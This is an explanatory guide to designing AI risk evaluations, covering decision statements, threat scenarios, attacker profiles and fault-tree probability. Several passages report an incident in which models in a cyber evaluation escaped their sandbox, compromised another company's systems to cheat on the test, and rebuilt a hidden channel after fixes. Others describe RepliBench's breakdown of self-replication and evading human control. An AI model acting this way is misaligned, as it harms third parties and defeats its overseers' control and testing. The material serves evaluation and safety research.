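# Turning an AI risk scenario into evaluation targets and tests

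## From a feared event to a test: the terms and the chain of steps

An AI evaluation is a structured test in which an evaluator gives an AI system questions, tasks or situations, then records and scores what it does. Government institutes, outside firms and the companies that build the most capable systems all run these tests. Some tests concern severe harm, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. Evaluators can't stage such an event to see whether the system makes it more likely. They can instead choose something related to the event that is safe to measure, and decide in advance what result would be bad enough to act on.

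NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual ways developers act on a test result. A developer whose system turns out to be very good at hacking or biology may make it refuse certain requests from the general public. A developer that catches its system lying, or doing things nobody assigned to it, may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release.

In an early statement of the whole programme, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities and use the results to inform decisions about training, deployment and security. Companies then wrote versions of this idea into their own policies, often called "frontier safety frameworks". In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, first published in August 2024, the evaluation organisation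 METR compared such policies and found the same core in every policy it covered: levels of capability that would cause concern, a commitment to test for them, and security and deployment measures in response. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which described its members' practice and sorted it into comparisons with earlier models, tests of single obstacles, and simulations of larger stretches of an attack. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers only tests that a machine can score, and leaves out studies with human participants, the building of new tests and the interpretation of results.

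### The terms

A threat model describes who or what could cause a kind of harm with an AI system, and roughly how. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from computer security in which AI models might enable security experts to create weapons that only states could build before. A risk scenario is one specific case of a threat model that states the actor, resources, target, time frame and outcome. In the paper's example, an expert uses an AI system to help develop malware on a par with Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and attacks a nuclear reactor out of personal resentment. Other writers, including the Frontier Model Forum, use "threat scenario" to mean much the same thing.

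A pathway is a sequence of steps that could lead to the scenario, and most scenarios have several. A bottleneck is a step that currently stops most actors, so helping an actor past it raises the chance of harm more than help with any other step.

Capability is what a model can do, including what it does only after someone has worked to draw it out, and propensity is what it tends to do. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own behaviour goes wrong. Its developer then needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence that the model will behave as intended. In a misuse scenario, a person supplies the harmful intent, so the evaluator mostly needs to know what the model can do and how easily a user can get round its refusals. If the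 feared event is a system acting against its developer's wishes, the evaluator also needs to know about propensity, unless the model is plainly not capable enough to cause the event.

Propensity is also harder to establish. A language model's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do given a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. An evaluator would need to observe the model across a wide range of settings, including some convincing enough to count as real opportunities.

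An evaluation target is the exact capability, behaviour or effect on people that the evaluator means to measure, under stated conditions. Its wording matters. Gekker and colleagues point out that "malicious code creation", "writing malware" and "writing code that evades the three most common EDR products" (EDR is security software that monitors individual machines) require different tests, which produce different results and inform different decisions.

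Measuring the target directly is often dangerous or too expensive, so the evaluator uses a proxy, which is a safer or cheaper task that stands in for it. For example, multiple-choice questions about biology can stand in for the ability to guide someone through laboratory work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating scoring pushes evaluators towards tasks a machine can score, and so towards proxies, without anyone having chosen to use them. Even a good measurement may not apply in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test.

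A threshold is the level of the target at which the decision changes, and the evaluator fixes it before running the test. A baseline is the result used for comparison, either what the same actor achieves without the model or what human experts achieve on the same task. Uplift is the difference the model makes to what an actor achieves, compared with the baseline. A model that outscores virologists on a written test has passed an expert baseline, but the score alone does not show that a novice would get further with the model than with a search engine.

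*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) includes that comparison in its definition of harmful uplift, which is the advantage a determined user gains from a model beyond what documents, search engines and ordinary software already provide. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support, and partly because safety researchers use it with risk in mind while researchers on human performance use it for any gain. As used here, uplift can be zero, or negative if the model misleads people.

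### The chain

Gekker and colleagues describe four steps that come before anyone designs a test: identify the decision, specify the threat models and scenarios, derive the critical capabilities, set the thresholds. With the steps of the scenario written out separately, and with what happens after the design added, the chain runs like this:

1. Decision: who will do what differently, depending on the result?
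2. Scenario: which actor, with which resources, does what to whom, and by when?
3. Steps: what would have to happen, in what order, for the scenario to come about?
4. Critical capability: at which of those steps would a model's help matter most?
5. Target and threshold: what exactly will the evaluator measure, and what level changes the decision?
6. Test: which task, under which conditions, measures the target or a fair proxy for it?
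7. Result: what did the model do, and how sure is the evaluator that it could not do more?
8. Action: deploy, restrict, delay, add safeguards, or test further.

Evaluators don't go through these steps just once, in order. Listing every threat model beforehand usually isn't feasible, so they revise the early steps while they build the tests, and they often decide what counts as unacceptable risk at the same time as they decide which capabilities matter. But every step has to be in place by the time they have a result, and the damage from a missing step depends on its place in the chain.

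Without a decision, there is no good reason to prefer one scoring method over another. Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, has one score for solving a whole task unguided and another for the share of sub-tasks solved. A model that gets nine-tenths of the way through a task and then fails scores zero on the whole task but high on the sub-tasks. The whole-task score suits someone worried about an AI system attacking on its own, but that zero could badly mislead someone worried about human attackers getting help with the hard parts, who should look at the sub-task score instead.

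Meta's framework starts from threat scenarios, identifies the "enabling capabilities" a model would need for them, and sets its threshold by whether the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Meta with mapping pathways but finds that it could identify the individual steps of each one more precisely, for example with event trees or fault trees, which are diagrams of how one event leads to another. The criticism seems fair, because an outsider who cannot see the steps cannot check whether Meta's list of capabilities is complete, or whether lacking one of them would stop anyone from carrying out a scenario.

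A test can also fail to measure the capability it was chosen for. Several groups have measured models' hacking skill with challenges from CSAW, a well-known security competition. Gekker and colleagues note that some of those challenges have little to do with security, such as one that involves finding a way through a maze. A high score on them may therefore reflect general computer science ability, and a low score may not mean that the model lacks hacking skill.

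If no threshold is set beforehand, people start arguing about what counts as dangerous after the result is in. Irregular, the company where Gekker and colleagues work, gives the same advice more plainly in *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, which accepts that people will disagree about thresholds and recommends having the disagreement at the design stage. By the time a finished model is waiting for release, some of the people involved have a strong interest in the answer.

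Public documents have linked test results to action only weakly. In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety. He was criticizing the reasoning rather than the tests. The companies may have had good grounds for their conclusions and left them out, but a reader could not tell. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, addresses the same gap by having developers disclose what they tested, how they tested it, and how the results informed their decisions.

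### The insider example

Gekker and colleagues apply their four steps to one case. A decision maker must decide whether to allow an AI system to be deployed, and fears that it could enable software developers without security expertise to attack critical infrastructure, such as power plants. The fear is nearly untestable as stated, because it covers any such developer, any facility and any kind of attack.

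They start by asking whether the decision maker will have only the evaluation as evidence, and whether experts will study the output or an automatic system will turn it into a verdict. They assume that experts analyse the results and then decide on deployment, that the decision maker is interested in the next year, and that only infrastructure in its own jurisdiction counts. These assumptions already reduce the work, since there is no need for a nuclear scenario if the state has no nuclear plants.

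Gekker and colleagues then narrow down the attacker. They keep every type of infrastructure but assume the decision maker worries only about insiders, meaning developers who work at these facilities. This assumption shortens the list of capabilities the most. A professional developer can already program, and an employee knows the facility at least roughly, so a model's help with programming, learning about the facility, or scouting it from outside adds little. Such a person probably lacks an intruder's skill at getting from one machine to more important ones on the same network, which security specialists call lateral movement. They choose lateral movement as the critical capability, together with the ability to keep running malicious code along the way.

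The last step is to set the level of capability that counts as dangerous. A model will probably cause no damage in a monitored network if most basic security products would catch its code before it did any harm. One possible threshold is therefore code that moves through the network from inside and that standard products would very likely miss. The working version uses a threshold that is easier to count. The AI system reaches it if, 10% of the time, it generates code that achieves lateral movement and causes damage, for instance by wiping the server it runs on. The evaluator can test this against the security products that meet the state's certification rules and that operators use now or will install within the year.

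These steps turn a vague fear about developers and infrastructure into a success rate on a described task against named defences. Gekker and colleagues present the 10% as a working assumption and do not argue for it over 1% or 50%. What it means depends on how many attempts the insider gets, which they do not state. Ten independent attempts at 10% each would give a chance of at least one success of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the first failure gets the insider caught, the chance stays at 10%.

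The threshold also has no baseline. The original fear was about what developers could do with the system's help, but the 10% describes code that the system generates and doesn't account for how often the same developers would succeed without it. That may be acceptable if such developers almost never succeed alone, but someone would have to check. Because the scenario was narrowed, a model that stays under 10% has passed a test that covers only insiders, in one jurisdiction, for one year. An outside attacker might find the scouting hardest, and this test would not detect a model's help with that.

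The example ends at the threshold and reports no test or result. Gekker and colleagues call their paper a practitioners' perspective and leave the experimental validation of its guidelines to future work, so nobody has yet shown that evaluations designed this way lead to better decisions than other evaluations. They also have a commercial interest in recommending careful evaluation design, because their company sells it. The company was founded in 2023 as Pattern Labs and is now called Irregular. SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) describes it as a partner of leading AI developers. In *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, Irregular says it spends much of its time building evaluations for governments and AI organisations, and reports millions in annual revenue. The international network's guidance also starts with the purpose of an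 evaluation before turning to what it should measure, which lends the order some support, but the network lists the Gekker paper in its bibliography and so did not arrive at that order entirely independently.

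## Stating the decision and making the scenario specific enough to test

A decision statement names who decides, between which options, by what date, and what each kind of mistake would cost. Imagine a developer whose new model is good at computer security, and a list of worries on which somebody has written "AI helps criminals attack hospitals". A usable statement might read: "On 1 December the release committee will publish the model's weights, offer the model to approved customers only, or keep it for the company's own staff." (Weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines.)

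The date of the decision limits which tests can inform it. If the committee meets in three weeks, a three-month study with human participants will finish too late unless it began more than two months ago.

An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a dangerous release, and one that is too strict can lead to needless restrictions. Gekker and colleagues add that people may lose trust in an overly strict evaluation and discount it when a real risk appears.

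The relative size of these losses determines how much doubt the committee can accept. Let p be the probability, given the test results, that release would lead to serious harm. Let L be the loss if it does, and C the loss from holding back a model that was in fact harmless. Releasing has the lower expected loss if pL < (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p < C/(C + L). If L is 99 times C, the committee should release only if p is below 1%. If it can withdraw the model quickly, and so limit L to nine times C, it can release if p is below 10%. Nobody knows these quantities well for a real model, but even with rough values the committee can see that the same test result may be good enough for one option and not for another.

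### How the type of release changes the tests

A small criminal group might want to shut down a hospital's patient records and demand a ransom. If the committee publishes the weights, the group can run the model privately and retrain it so that it stops refusing. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer can then no longer update a filter, cut anyone off or recall the copies. Testing whether the original model refuses would therefore be mostly wasted effort, so the evaluator should test a copy with the refusals trained away and allow for better tools that people will build around it later.

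What the group can already download also matters. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested the model on questions about biological laboratory work, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. Zhang reports that OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

With a limited release, the group needs its own account or one stolen from an approved customer. The evaluator still tests whether the model could help, but must also have people with the group's skills try to get past its refusals, and measure how soon the developer would notice. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, advises developers to consider every level of access an attacker might have, then find the lowest level at which a red team (people who attack the system on the developer's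 behalf) can succeed.

If the developer keeps the model for its own staff, the group would have to steal the weights or recruit an employee. The useful tests are then attempts to break into the developer's systems and a check on what a malicious insider could take. The model's skill at attacking hospitals still matters, because it determines how well the developer must guard the model.

Internal use also raises a scenario that involves no criminals. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from a Washington think tank, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. Models in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A committee that chooses internal use therefore needs to test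 its own containment and what the model does when it finds a way out.

### Filling in the scenario

"AI helps criminals attack hospitals" could mean a gang encrypting records, a fraudster sending false invoices, or someone tampering with an infusion pump. An evaluator can narrow it down by filling in the eight fields in the table below. The entries assume a limited release and are invented, though the group resembles an example from Zhang.

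| Field | Entry | Tests it adds | Tests it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and skill | A group out for money, good with AI tools, with general security knowledge but none of hospitals | Help with researching an unfamiliar target | Trials in which veteran intruders use the model |
| Money, people and time | Up to $1 million, five people, one month | Work over several sessions, divided between people | Single-sitting question tests as the main evidence |
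| Access to the model | An approved customer's stolen account | Attempts to get round refusals and monitoring | Retraining of the weights |
| What the actor has already | Bought malware, rented servers, search engines, older open-weight models | A comparison group with all of this but without the new model | Writing simple malware from scratch |
| Target | Record systems of mid-sized hospitals in one country | A practice network laid out like such a hospital's | Medical devices, power supply, cloud companies |
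| Outcome | Staff at one hospital cannot open patient records for 24 hours | An attack carried through to a dummy record system | Data theft, invoice fraud |
| Existing defences | Standard security software, two-step login, offline backups, monitoring in office hours | Whether and when the defenders notice, and how fast they recover | Attacks on unprotected machines |
| Period of validity | Twelve months from release | A repeat test after a year, or after a major change to the model | Attack tools and defences that nobody expects within the year |

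The test will not detect anything in the last column, so the evaluator should keep those entries as candidates for other scenarios. Some entries are also open to dispute. Zhang gives his criminal group no more than a week, reasoning that it wants quick money, but a month seems safer. He cites figures for 2025 from the security company Mandiant, in which intruders had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone detected them. Only about 42% of cases fell within a week, and the figures leave out preparation before the break-in, so a one-week limit would exclude most of those intrusions.

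The word "criminals" also covers groups of different sizes. Zhang places the ransomware group Conti in a spending bracket of $1 million to $10 million. An evaluator worried about a group like Conti would have to restore some of the tests that the table removes, starting with trials by experienced intruders.

The baseline is the scenario's entry for what the actor already has. The CSIS essay describes an actor's resources as a ladder towards a gate, which stands for the harmful outcome. States, criminal organisations and laboratories start with different rungs, and AI adds some of the missing ones. The group in the hospital scenario can buy malware, so a model that writes more of it adds little. But the group knows nothing about hospital systems, so a model that explains them might add a lot. The essay also recommends asking whether the same capability strengthens the defence. A hospital could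 use the model to find its own weaknesses first, but this helps only if it has staff with time to fix them.

The outcome in the table is the last event that a practice network can reproduce. The harm people fear most is patients dying, but no safe test can measure that, so someone who knows hospitals has to estimate how a day without records would affect patients.

If the committee were considering an open-weight release, two rows would change most. The group's access would become full control of the model, so the scenario would have to include retraining again, and tests of refusals would be nearly pointless. The period of validity would no longer have a natural end, because after twelve months the developer could repeat the test but couldn't withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

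### Describing the attacker

Zhang's paper, a Tsinghua University master's project posted in August 2026, offers a standard way to describe attackers. He went through the safety policies of twelve AI companies, as they stood in April 2026, and collected every description of an attacker. Magic, which builds coding models, described an attacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million for computing. Other companies used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for either cyber attacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two companies can therefore appear to measure the same risk while assuming quite different attackers.

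His taxonomy has six attributes, each with four or five tiers. An attacker's profile consists of one tier, or a range of tiers, for each attribute.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Suggestion for test design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do | Match the effort to bring out the model's abilities to the tier |
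| Prior domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery | Supply the steps the actor could already manage |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people doing everything | An institution of 100 or more | Use several sessions and divided roles |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, purpose-built facilities | State which tier the test environment represents |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Scale the test's budget to the actor's |
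| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | Give participants time to learn the environment |

Zhang bases some of the tiers on records of real attacks. For the money tiers, he draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. He calls the top tier preliminary because few such cases exist.

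Zhang's comparison of the criminal group with a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology shows the advantage of a detailed profile over a label like "moderately capable". The researcher works alone with little money, but has months to spend and access to a university laboratory. A model that recites facts would be little help to someone with that training, so Zhang suggests testing help with planning, with doctoral or postdoctoral researchers as participants. For the criminal group, he suggests testing whether the model speeds up research on a target and lets people carry out attacks they lack the expertise for. He wants companies to publish such profiles before they test, and outside auditors to check that the tests match them.

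The tiers are harder to apply than they look. Zhang describes the criminals' fluency with AI as "intermediate" but assigns them the "advanced" tier for it. He says they rent their infrastructure but gives them an infrastructure tier he defines by ownership and control. He also puts the microbiologist, who has little experience beyond consumer chatbots, in a tier meant for people who run their own models. Zhang checks his taxonomy against a published list of criteria but reports no trial in which two people classified the same attacker independently. The taxonomy also leaves out motive and the number of such attackers, so an evaluator can use it to design a test but needs other evidence to estimate how likely an attack is.

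### Official guidance and company practice

NIST's draft includes both motive and numbers. Before training a model, a developer lists "threat profiles" and records why it thinks the list covers enough. Each profile identifies the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. The developer then estimates likelihood and impact, taking account of the tools attackers already have, physical barriers such as restricted materials, and how well society could defend itself. NIST discusses time and resources mainly in its advice on red teams. If a red team has less of either than the attacker would, NIST suggests making the team's task easier, for instance by giving it more access or dividing the task into parts.

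These guidelines are voluntary and unfinished. The consultation on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* listed no final version in December 2025.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the code's safety and security chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chapter's measure on scenarios is a single sentence that commits signatories to developing "appropriate systemic risk scenarios", in appropriate number and detail, for each risk they have identified. It does not list the fields a scenario must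 contain, so it does not by itself rule out a scenario like "AI helps criminals attack hospitals".

Under the chapter, signatories carry out a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, such as dates, stages of development or amounts of computing. They review their whole framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss with their own or similar models suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

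Most companies publish even less than NIST recommends. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' documents from 0 to 100% on how they model risks. Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the others between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or pathways. xAI's was a five-step account of how someone might use AI to develop a biological or chemical weapon. No company published probability and severity scores for its risk models, so outsiders can't tell which scenarios a company considers most urgent.

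Meta's main published cyber scenario specifies the target, the defences and the outcome. It describes an automated attack on a company network that has all current security updates and multi-factor login, with ransom or theft of important intellectual property as the goal. Its baseline is the price of similar services on the black market. But it doesn't identify the attacker, and it gives the timeframe only as "a short amount of time", which could mean an hour or a month. An evaluator could build the practice network from this description but would have to guess how long to let the attack run.

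The scores reflect whether a company has published a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company may have detailed scenarios that it keeps private, which would be understandable for biological weapons. The study assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The harm nobody wrote down

A team that has filled in all eight fields may stop thinking about anything outside them. The companies' documents lend this worry some support, since all twelve scored between 0 and 10% on having a process for finding new kinds of risk. NIST concedes that misuse of general-purpose models is difficult to anticipate, because people can apply them in areas the developer never considered. In the Hugging Face incident, a security test itself turned into an attack on another company, a possibility that nobody working from the hospital table would have asked about.

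A vague scenario doesn't make a test broader. Every test has participants, a time limit and a target, and if the evaluator hasn't chosen them, whoever sets up the test will choose them by default. To cover more cases, the evaluator has to write several scenarios for each threat model. NIST notes, for example, that a criminal organisation and a state might use automated discovery of software weaknesses in different ways, which makes two profiles for one capability.

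Different scenarios also share steps. In the Hugging Face incident, the models gained higher privileges and moved between systems. Both steps appear in Meta's scenario, and moving between systems is the critical capability in the insider example. Testing these steps therefore provides evidence about attacks that nobody has described yet. Such a test would not have shown that the models in the incident would take the steps without instructions, which is a matter of propensity.

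Revising the scenarios after incidents is the weaker part of the reply. According to one timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the attack. OpenAI fixed the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training, and the agents recreated their communication channel within days. If that account is right, OpenAI learned too little from the near miss. For open weights, revision helps with the next model but does nothing about copies already in circulation.

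It makes sense to reserve some testing time for testers who aren't given a scenario. METR (2025) includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours in an outline framework based on the EU Code. Anything these testers find can become a new scenario, with its own fields to fill in.

### Signs of an untestable scenario

A cheap check is to give the scenario to two test designers and have them work separately. If they come back with different participants, different targets or different ideas of success, the scenario isn't ready. The usual faults are these:

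- No result would change the decision, because the committee has already made up its mind or has only one option.
- The actor is a label. "Terrorists" or "a well-resourced group" doesn't tell the designer whom to recruit or how long to give them.
- The scenario gives no baseline, so any success in the test looks like the model's doing.
- The outcome is an adjective. Two people can watch the same test and disagree about whether "severe disruption" occurred.
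- The obstacle that actually stops the actor is one the model can't affect. CSIS gives the example of propaganda, which AI can write in bulk without supplying an audience that trusts it. A test of the writing would show little about political influence unless the scenario gives the actor an audience.
- The scenario has no end date, so a pass from two years ago still counts as evidence after attackers' tools and the model itself have changed.

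## Breaking the scenario into steps and choosing which capabilities to test

To cut staff off from patient records, the group in the hospital scenario has to get into the hospital's network, reach the record system from there, and keep the records unavailable for 24 hours despite the hospital's backups. These three steps form one route, and all of them have to succeed. The group may also have alternative ways to complete a step, such as getting into the network with a stolen password or through a flaw in a web server. A fault tree uses AND to join steps that must all succeed and OR to join alternatives.

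An action belongs on the list of steps only if failing at it would end the attempt. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule in nine models of AI-assisted attacks built at SaferAI, a research organisation. Some of the models assign no separate probability to "evading the defences", because an intruder who is caught while moving through the network has already failed at the movement step. Counting that failure twice would make the attack look harder than it is.

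### From steps to a probability

The chance of completing a route is the product of the chances of its steps:

P(route) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of that step given that the earlier ones succeeded. With invented numbers for the hospital, the effect of a model's help looks like this:

| | Enter the network | Reach the record system | Keep records down for 24 hours | Whole route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
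| Without the model | 90% | 5% | 50% | 2.25% |
| Model helps with entry | 99% | 5% | 50% | 2.475% |
| Model helps with reaching the records | 90% | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |

Raising the 5% step to 50% multiplies the group's chance of success by ten, while raising the 90% step to 99% multiplies it by 1.1. These ratios don't depend on the probabilities of the other steps, which cancel out.

Help with a step can therefore multiply the route's chance of success by at most 1/p, where p is the step's chance of success without the model. The limit is 20 for reaching the records and 1.11 for entry. To save work, Murray and colleagues don't ask experts how AI would change a step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time. Even perfect help with such a step would multiply the route's chance of success by less than 1.2.

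If the group can try several independent routes, with chances R₁ to Rₖ, the scenario happens unless all of them fail:

P(scenario) = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × … × (1 − Rₖ)

Suppose the group could also bribe an employee, and that this works 30% of the time. Without the model, the chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − 0.9775 × 0.7, or about 32%. If the model raises the network route's success rate from 2.25% to 22.5%, the combined chance rises to about 46%. An evaluator who tested only the network route would correctly report a tenfold increase, but the overall chance of a successful attack on the hospital would have risen by less than half.

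The formula also assumes that the group has the time and money to try every route. If it can make only one attempt, its chance of success is that of the route it picks. Murray and colleagues therefore distinguish OR, where an attacker can try all the alternatives, from CHOICE, where the attacker must pick one.

### Where independence fails

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along a route is exact as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. It goes wrong when an evaluator measures the steps separately and multiplies the scores. Suppose half of all criminal groups include a skilled intruder and always complete two particular steps, while the other groups always fail both. Each step then has a success rate of 50%, and the product is 25%. But a randomly chosen group completes both steps 50% of the time, because the same skill determines success at both. Multiplying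 separate scores can also overestimate the chance of success, since a clumsy break-in may succeed but alert the staff who stop the next step.

Routes can share an obstacle. For example, the group might have two ways into the network that each work 60% of the time, but either way it must then defeat offline backups, which it can do in 10% of hospitals. Each route has a 6% chance of success, and the formula for independent routes gives a total of 11.6%. That total is too high because the routes aren't independent: backups that hold against one also hold against the other. The chance that at least one way in works is 84%, and multiplying that once by 10% gives the correct total of 8.4%.

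The number of steps can also distort the estimate. Five steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 59%, while twenty give 12%. Dividing the same attack into more steps, and assigning each a seemingly cautious 90%, therefore makes it look much less likely without adding any information about it. Comparing the result with an outside figure, such as the share of similar attacks that succeed, is a useful check.

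### Grounds for choosing a step

An evaluator who can't test every step has three good reasons to pick a particular one.

A step with a low success rate may be a bottleneck. In the table, that step is reaching the record system, where the group now fails 19 times in 20. But a low success rate isn't enough by itself, because the model must also be able to affect the obstacle.

The step to test may be the hardest one, especially when the scenario has an AI system acting alone. The system then has to manage every step itself, so reliable failure at one unavoidable step is enough to rule out the route, and the hardest step is the natural place to look for such a failure. The hardest step isn't necessarily a bottleneck for human attackers. Writing good malware is hard, for example, but the group in the hospital scenario buys it.

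The step may also limit how many attacks the group can carry out. If the group needs six days to research a hospital and four to attack it, it can make three attempts in a month. If a model cuts the research to one day, the group can make six. Assuming each attempt has an independent 2.25% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 6.6% to 12.8%, although no step has become more likely to succeed. A test that records only whether the model completed the research would not detect this, so the evaluator has to record the time and cost as well.

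### Finding bottlenecks in past attacks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for bottlenecks in the record of real attacks. They started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and with Google's files on past break-ins. They chose seven kinds of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware and attacks that exploit unreported flaws. They then divided attacks into the seven phases of the Cyberattack Chain, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin.

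To find out which phases take the most resources, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen famous attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet and the 2017 theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. Each expert took two attacks and estimated how many working days and how much money a median Google security expert would need to repeat each phase without AI. A second expert checked each estimate or made a separate one. The researchers valued working time at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

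| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization (preparing the attack tools) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery (getting the tools to the target) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to run them) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation (staying on the machine) | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control (steering from outside) | 3 | 6.4% |
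| Actions on objectives (theft, damage) | 5 | 17.6% |

These figures are shares of an attack's total cost. The costs of the steps add up, whereas the probabilities of completing each step multiply. If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. This helps an evaluator judge scale, but it doesn't show how often attackers fail at weaponization, because the thirteen cases are all attacks that got far enough to become famous. They leave out people who gave up partway, and an evaluator would most like to know which step stopped them.

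The 10% threshold is also low. An even split across the seven phases would give each about 14%, so every phase would count as a bottleneck. Some averages depend heavily on one case. Without the SolarWinds espionage operation, the mean cost of the last phase drops from $525,000 to $16,500. A phase that takes a Google expert two days may stop the hospital group altogether, so someone worried about less skilled attackers would have to repeat the survey with those attackers in mind.

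To test the skills behind the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 unpublished hacking challenges from Irregular. They gave an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model of early 2025, up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding discovery and identification), 30% in malware development, 11% in gathering information and 6% in exploiting vulnerabilities. It often failed because it made small errors in commands, which can ruin a long sequence, or because it kept trying variations on one generic approach.

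Dividing the attack into phases helped here by revealing a gap in test coverage. Existing tests focused most on exploiting vulnerabilities, this model's worst skill, and often neglected evasion, its best. The 50 challenges were spread over four skills, so each success rate is based on few tasks, but the gap in coverage doesn't depend on the exact rates.

The end of the method is less complete. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to express the results as a change in attackers' costs, but they report solve rates and a colour-coded chart of potential savings, without measured times or prices. They judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities and that AI of the time mostly added speed and scale. That may well have been right, but a reader can't use a 30% solve rate to calculate how much cheaper malware became.

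### Requirement sets

When a scenario has several routes, one list of capabilities is not enough. A requirement set is a combination of capabilities that suffices, taken together, for one route. The model poses the risk if it meets any one of the sets. For the hospital group, three might be:

- deceive staff into giving up a password, move through the network, defeat the backups
- exploit a flaw in a web server, move through the network, defeat the backups
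- coach a bribed employee who already has access, defeat the backups

If the model can't exploit web servers, that rules out only the second route. If it can't help with moving through the network, the bribed employee is still a danger. Defeating the backups is the only requirement in all three sets, so convincing evidence that the model can't help with it would rule out help with the whole scenario, provided that the group can't defeat the backups by itself and the list of routes is complete. To establish the risk, the evaluator has to show that the model meets every requirement in at least one set.

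An average score across capabilities doesn't show whether a model meets any of the sets. A model that scores 90% on everything except the backups, where it scores zero, has a high average but meets none of them, while a model with a lower average might meet one.

The sets also change with the actor and the kind of release. The hospital group can buy malware, so none of the sets includes writing it. An AI system that tries to copy itself onto other computers would normally have to steal its own weights first, but not if its developer has published them.

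### Testing the parts in place of the whole

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, breaks down what an AI agent would need to replicate across the internet without human help. It uses a modified fault tree to identify four capabilities: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, getting a copy running on new machines, and keeping the copy running there without humans regaining control. It divides these further until each branch ends in something testable, which gives 20 families of tasks. In one, the agent opens an account with a cloud provider. In another, it sets up copies of itself on a network of machines, and each copy must be able to do the same. All the tasks run in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

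The institute tested seven models and scored them by pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and above 50% on the hardest versions of 9.

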